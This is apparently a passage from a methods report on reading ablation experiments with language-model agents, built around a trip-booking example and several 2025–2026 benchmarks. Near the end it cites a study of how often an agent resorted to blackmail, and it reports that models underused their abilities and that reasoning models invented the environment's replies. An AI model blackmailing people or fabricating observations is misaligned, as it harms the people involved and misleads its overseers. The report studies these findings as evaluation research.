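
The same caution applies to comparisons that researchers hope will show no difference. Tang and colleagues wanted their simulated operator to stand in for people. Agents finished with the best possible plan in 77% of tasks with the simulated operator (interval 65% to 89%) and 82% with human operators (70% to 92%). The intervals mostly overlap, but they are wide enough that there could still be a large difference. Tang and colleagues rightly label them as descriptive, not as tests of equivalence.

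An equivalence test is used to check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. The experimenter fixes a margin, say 5 points in either direction, then tests the claim that the true effect is 5 points or more and the claim that it is −5 points or less. If the experimenter can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies within the margin. Equivalently, they can check that the whole 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimate, falls between −5 and 5.

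Suppose another assistant books the best trip in 48% of 1,000 tasks with the summary and in 49% of 1,000 without it. If the runs are independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 90% interval from −2.7 to 4.7, so the summary counts as harmless. The same percentages from 200 tasks would give an interval from −7.2 to 9.2. With scores near 50%, no result from 200 independent tasks could pass, because the interval would be wider than the margin allows.

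The experimenter has to set the margin before collecting the data, since otherwise they could pick one just wide enough to pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its margins in advance and also compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The booking experiment could make a similar comparison by running the baseline twice. If the two baselines differ by more than expected from the calculated error, the calculation has missed a source of variation.

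Showing that two changes do not interact takes even more data than showing that they do. Even if the true interaction were zero, an experiment with a 5-point margin, 80% power and independent runs would need about 3,000 tasks per condition. With far fewer tasks, the experimenter can report the estimate and its interval, and leave open whether the effects are additive.

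## What an ablation shows about cause

Suppose that telling the original booking assistant the user's value of time raises its score from 36% to 62%, and that all the controls and checks come out well. Concluding that the assistant had been failing because it didn't know the value still requires several assumptions, because the experiment itself supports only a narrower claim.

### The quantity an ablation estimates

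For each task i, let pᵢ(1) be the probability that the assistant books the best trip when the prompt states the value, and pᵢ(0) the probability when it doesn't. Over n tasks, the ablation estimates

(1/n) Σ [pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0)].

The difference in scores is the average effect of adding this exact sentence, for this model on these tasks. The experimenter keeps everything else the same, so the result is good evidence that adding the sentence raised the score. It doesn't show what a different sentence would do or how another model would respond.

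In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an agent has 15 experiments to work out why a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, has lost output. It succeeds if it recommends a fix that works and correctly explains the cause. The agent normally sees only its latest result and its own notes. Seeing the full history instead raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on 54 problems from 41% to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%.

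GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did no better with the full history. So limited memory held back some agents, but we can't say it explains why agents in general fail at this benchmark. The result for GPT-6.1 Sol is itself uncertain, because two of its runs under identical conditions differed by 20 points.

### Whether the change altered only one thing

Psychologists and brain researchers have long used cognitive subtraction. To study how people retrieve names, for example, they might scan volunteers while they name pictured objects, scan them again while they only look at the pictures, and subtract the second result from the first. This works only if adding a mental step leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption known as pure insertion.

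Friston and colleagues rejected this assumption in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) and proposed testing it with factorial designs. Their experiment varied object recognition and name retrieval separately. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, which responds when people recognise objects, but it strongly changed how the region responded to objects. A researcher who studied name retrieval alone would have concluded that the region played no part in it.

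For the booking assistant, this is the earlier assumption that the stages are separable. If stating the value also improved the arithmetic, the 26-point gain would include that improvement. Running all four conditions can reveal an interaction between the value and the summary, but not a side effect that the experimenter never varied.

In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of supplying a research design, an input that clearly has several parts. Nine models read about the setting of a published economics study and committed to a design for estimating a causal effect, including what to estimate and which groups to compare. They then wrote code to apply it to artificial data that matched the study's structure. With their own designs, the models recovered the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of tests. When the researchers replaced each model's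 design with a reference design, the rate rose to 51.5%.

The reference design came with instructions on details such as units, which observations to include and how to calculate the standard error. Models that used their own designs had to settle these details themselves. The standard error instructions explain little of the gain, since recovery of the estimate alone rose from 21.1% to 53.6%, but the other instructions may explain much of it. On four studies added later, putting more of these instructions into the reference design raised recovery from 22.2% to 39.8%.

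The gain was larger where the model's own design had passed a check against the reference (40.2 points) than where it had failed (25.4 points), which is another reason to doubt that the gain came mainly from correcting bad designs. However, the models whose designs failed were also less likely to write code that ran, which would have limited their gains.

### Why a cause need not be the only cause

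A but-for cause of a failure is something without which the failure would not have happened. If the assistant fails a task without the value but would have succeeded with it, the value's absence is a but-for cause of the failure.

A failure can have several but-for causes. In the earlier pattern where either change alone raised the score from 36% to 80%, stating the value rescued 88 tasks, and so did dropping the summary. The total of 176 rescues exceeds the 128 tasks the assistant had failed because many failures had both causes and were counted twice. The effects of separate ablations therefore can't be read as shares of the failures.

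A large effect also doesn't show that something is the largest cause, because the experimenter can compare only the changes they tried. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the reference design added 36.5 points, but 48.5% of tests still failed. In the 66 combinations of model and study where the code ran with both designs, recovery rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. This suggests that most of the remaining failures came from code that didn't run, although these 66 combinations may not be typical. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the design matters but isn't sufficient, and they don't claim to show what share of the errors each cause produced.

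Supplying a result can also repair a mistake from an earlier step. Suppose the assistant adds correctly but infers $20 an hour instead of $40. Giving it the correct total for each offer would fix its bookings, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it couldn't add. The gain shows only that something went wrong at or before the step whose result the experimenter supplied.

### When removing a real cause doesn't help

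If stating the value had left the score at 36%, it would be just as risky to conclude that the missing value didn't matter. The assistant might have ignored the value, or a second obstacle, such as weak arithmetic, might have kept the score down.

Chen and colleagues designed some of their production problems to have a second obstacle. In one type, two controls work mainly in combination, so an agent that adjusts them one at a time sees little effect from either. In another, two independent causes each account for part of the lost output. A fix passes only if it achieves at least 90% of the best known fix's improvement, so correcting only one cause raises output but usually still counts as a failure. No model fixed more than 6% of the problems with two independent causes.

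A score that gives credit for partial improvement can reveal causes that can't be seen in a pass/fail score. For the booking assistant, the experimenter could record how many dollars worse each booked trip was than the best one, counting both the price and the value of time. If telling the assistant the value of time cut the average loss from $60 to $35, then the lack of that information caused part of the loss, even if the assistant still rarely booked the best trip.

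A system may also compensate for a change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers, which combine information from different places in the text, one at a time in a seven-billion-parameter language model. In several cases a later layer contributed more and made up for some of the loss, so the damage to the output was smaller than the disabled layer's normal contribution.

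Something similar could happen when an experimenter changes the task. An assistant that no longer has to write a summary might write the user a long explanation instead. If the extra writing was disturbing its choice of trip, the score would stay low, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the summary wasn't the cause.

### What an average can hide

A clear average gain doesn't explain each failure. The original assistant's results on the 200 tasks were:

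| | Right with the value stated | Wrong with the value stated |
|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 66 | 6 |
| Wrong at baseline | 58 | 70 |

With the value stated, the assistant succeeded on 58 of the 128 tasks it had previously failed, or 45%. It would probably have succeeded on some of these in a rerun of the baseline, so the missing value was a necessary cause of fewer than 58 failures. The other 70 tasks failed even with the value stated.

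The net gain is 52 tasks, but a very different set of results could produce the same number. Suppose the fastest trip is best in 140 tasks and a slower one in the other 60:

| Best trip | Tasks | Right at baseline | Right with the value stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest | 140 | 24 | 124 |
| A slower one | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| All tasks | 200 | 72 | 124 |

The score again rises from 36% to 62%. But the assistant now books the fastest trip almost regardless of price, so it fails all 48 tasks where it had correctly chosen a slower trip. The sentence mainly pushed the assistant towards speed rather than supplying missing knowledge. Experimenters should report gains and losses separately, and break them down by task features chosen in advance.

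### Whether the remaining failures show inability

The original assistant still failed 66 tasks when its prompt included the value and the method. It may have been unable to do them, or it may have skipped the arithmetic.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to tell these apart. It defines goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it was given. In one task, a model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It didn't know the blocks' heights, but it could measure each block as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10% each time.

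The researchers separately tested how accurately each model estimated the height of one block when it had nothing else to do. They then simulated the tower task by adding errors drawn from that test to the true heights, choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recording the real height of that tower. The average over many simulations predicts how well the model would do if it measured every block as carefully as it had measured one. The score is

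goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

A score of 1 means the model fully used its measured abilities, and 0 means it did no better than choosing at random. A model can score 1 and still build poor towers if it is bad at measuring.

Most models scored below 1 on this task. All of them took fewer measurements per block than when they only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

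The longer conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall. In a control, the researchers took the Gemini models through the same steps in one conversation, asking for each block's height in turn and then for the tower. The models generally did better than on the original task. Gemini 2.0 Flash also built taller towers when told to "really go for it", but they still fell short of the predicted height.

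The same calculation works for the booking assistant. Suppose it gets every total right in 90% of tasks when it only has to work out the totals. The earlier experiment showed that it books the best trip in 95% of tasks when it is given the totals. If errors in the two steps are independent, it should succeed in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of tasks, or 171 of 200. It succeeded in 134, or 67%, so inability at the separate steps would explain about 29 of the 66 failures, leaving 37 unexplained. If a random choice were right 25% of the time, its goal-directedness would be (67 − 25) / (85.5 − 25) = 0.69.

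The 37 unexplained failures aren't necessarily due to low effort. The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues showed that a model can be almost perfect at each step and much worse at the whole task. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model has the knowledge needed to combine the steps, and their logs nearly always supported this. But a model may have that knowledge and still have difficulty combining the steps.

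The number of measurements is therefore better evidence of low effort than the score alone. For the booking assistant, the experimenter could count how many totals it worked out before it chose a trip. Even if it worked out only a few, it might have been pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answer short, which developers may train models to do. Everitt and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

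The scorer and a limit on response length may also be responsible for some failures. In a separate part of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had seven models analyse 100 artificial datasets. Their first scorer marked as wrong 56.1% of the programs that ran. After three corrections, the figure was 15.5%. In the experiment on study designs, the length limit cut off 35 responses, 29 of which were programs that then failed to run. The limit may therefore account for some of the 48.5% of tests that failed with the reference design.

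### Supplying a value the model would not have reached

The summary might interfere with the booking directly, or it might make the assistant infer the value of time less accurately. In causal inference terms, the inferred value is an intermediate variable between the summary and the booking. Stating the true value fixes this variable, so any remaining effect of the summary is direct.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the effect of one variable while another is fixed at a chosen level a controlled direct effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) writes it as

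CDE(m) = E{Y(1,m) − Y(0,m)},

where E is the average, the first index shows whether the treatment is present, and m is the level of the intermediate variable. This report puts the two indices in the other order, so the controlled direct effect of dropping the summary, with the value fixed at its true level, is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0). For the newer booking assistant, that is 80% − 60% = 20 points.

Pearl's example shows why the chosen level matters. A drug causes headaches, so a patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has an effect if we fix the aspirin at a positive dose, but not if we hold it at zero, the patient's dose without the drug. Pearl defines the natural direct effect as the effect at the level that would have occurred without the treatment.

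The booking assistant could be in the same position. Suppose it always assumes $20 an hour when the prompt doesn't state a rate. In the example from the start of this report, it would book the seven-hour trip with or without a summary. If the prompt states $40, the faster trip is better, but the summary might distract the assistant from noticing this. The summary would then have a controlled direct effect at $40, but no effect on bookings when the prompt doesn't state a rate.

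The natural effect describes what the summary does in the original benchmark. To estimate it, the experimenter could read the value the assistant inferred in each baseline run and state that value in two new runs, one with the summary and one without. Pearl notes that measuring this in patients would require testing the same people with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. A language model can start each run afresh, but the experimenter still has to find the inferred value in the log.

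The information effect also depends on the level that the experimenter imposes. In the simple account of the newer assistant's scores, the assistant inferred the right value in 60% of tasks and, when it had the right value, compared the offers correctly 60% of the time. Stating the value, which is equivalent to perfect inference, raised the score by 24 points, from 36% to 60%. Training that improved inference from 60% to 80% would raise the score only to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, a gain of 12 points. A developer shouldn't expect the full 24 points from training unless inference becomes perfect.

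The 24 points are not an indirect effect of the summary either. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns against this reading, because changing the intermediate variable while holding the treatment fixed doesn't show how much of the treatment's effect passes through that variable. In the simple account, stating the value helped even though the summary didn't affect the inference.

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces controlled direct effects to Robins's 1986 work and says that the researcher must be able to describe a well-defined intervention on the intermediate variable. Stating that the user values an hour at $40 is such an intervention, unlike "making the assistant understand the user."

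### Testing lesion reasoning on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied this reasoning to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, whose workings engineers fully understand. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. In a simulation of the chip, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

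Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 were necessary for all three games. The other 385 were necessary for only one or two. Each transistor performs a small part of some simple function, such as addition, and the games use those functions differently. A researcher who finds that Donkey Kong is the only game that won't start without a certain transistor has therefore learned almost nothing about what that transistor does, and it would be misleading to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

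*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with an imaginary researcher who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She learns that the display needs the video card, but she doesn't learn how the computer works.

Jonas and Kording think their experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Similarly, a benchmark task such as booking a trip draws on many abilities, so a change in the score may reveal little about any one of them. Testing separately whether a model can add prices would be more informative.

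The analogy fails in other respects. Removing a transistor damages the machine, while changing a prompt leaves the model intact and changes its problem. If the assistant succeeds once it is given the value, we learn that it can do the remaining steps. If a game fails once a transistor is removed, we learn only that something depended on that transistor. The experimenter also knows what "$40 an hour" means and can work out which bookings it should change. Someone who didn't already understand the circuit couldn't have predicted from a transistor's position that removing it would stop Donkey Kong but not Pitfall.

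But changing a prompt is less precise than removing a transistor. Jonas and Kording knew exactly which component they removed, and their processor behaved the same way on every run. Adding a sentence to a prompt can affect everything the model does afterward, and the same prompt may produce a different result on the next run.

### Evidence that strengthens a causal reading

Varying the amount of help is more convincing than making a single comparison. Besides the range of $35 to $45, the experimenter could give the booking assistant a range of $20 to $60, which settles fewer of the tasks. If the missing value was the problem, the wider range should help mainly in the tasks it settles. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a reminder about travel time.

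Chen and colleagues varied the number of experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 could run. With 30 instead of 15, its success rate rose by 13 points. With 8, the share of problems where its recommended fix worked fell by 13 points, although this fall could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Both results support the view that the number of experiments was limiting the model. But more help won't always improve the score. In some of their problems, a control restores output only within a certain range and does less beyond it.

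Predicting the result in advance keeps the experimenter from fitting an explanation to whatever happens. For example, before running the wrong-value test, the experimenter can list the bookings that should change. If the assistant changes those bookings and few others, the match is unlikely to be luck.

**Traces**, the records of what the assistant did at each step, help explain why the score changed. If the missing value caused the failures, the traces should show a wrong value, or none, in most of the 58 tasks that the assistant failed at baseline but got right after the sentence was added. If it had already worked out $40 in half of them, the sentence must have helped in some other way in those tasks.

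Traces can also suggest which ablation to run. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tested a control that affected the cause, and moved it in the right direction, in almost 90% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 44%. The GPT models tried a complete working fix in only about half of their attempts. In the rest, they usually lacked a second control or the right setting. We therefore expect that a list of the relevant controls would help Claude more than the GPT models, and that the right settings would help the GPT models. The researchers did not run these ablations, and they say it would take further controlled experiments to tell whether a failure came from causal reasoning, statistics or search.

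**Replication with other wordings** shows whether the effect comes from the information or from one particular sentence. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval, each in five versions with the same relevant facts. The rate at which a model took a given action differed by up to 99 percentage points between versions. They also cite an earlier experiment that measured how often an agent resorted to blackmail. Calling the agent "the AI system" instead of using a name changed that rate more than removing its conflict of goals did. An experimenter who tried only one wording could have mistaken an effect of the name for an effect of the goals.

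Test settings should be varied in the same way, since *Beyond Benchmarks* found that changing them can reverse the ranking of models. For the booking assistant, gains of 22 to 28 points across five wordings would support the claim about the value of time, while gains of 2 to 50 points would suggest that much of the improvement depended on the wording.

**Replication with other models and new tasks** shows how far the result extends. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on six new studies, and the reference designs raised recovery from 6.1% to 24.1%. However, they had settled every instruction before running the models only for the last two studies. In those two, the whole gain came from two Claude models, while the other models recovered 0.5% with their own designs and nothing with the reference designs. The Claude models may have gained because they were more capable, or because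 they shared conventions with the Claude-based agents that built the reference designs.
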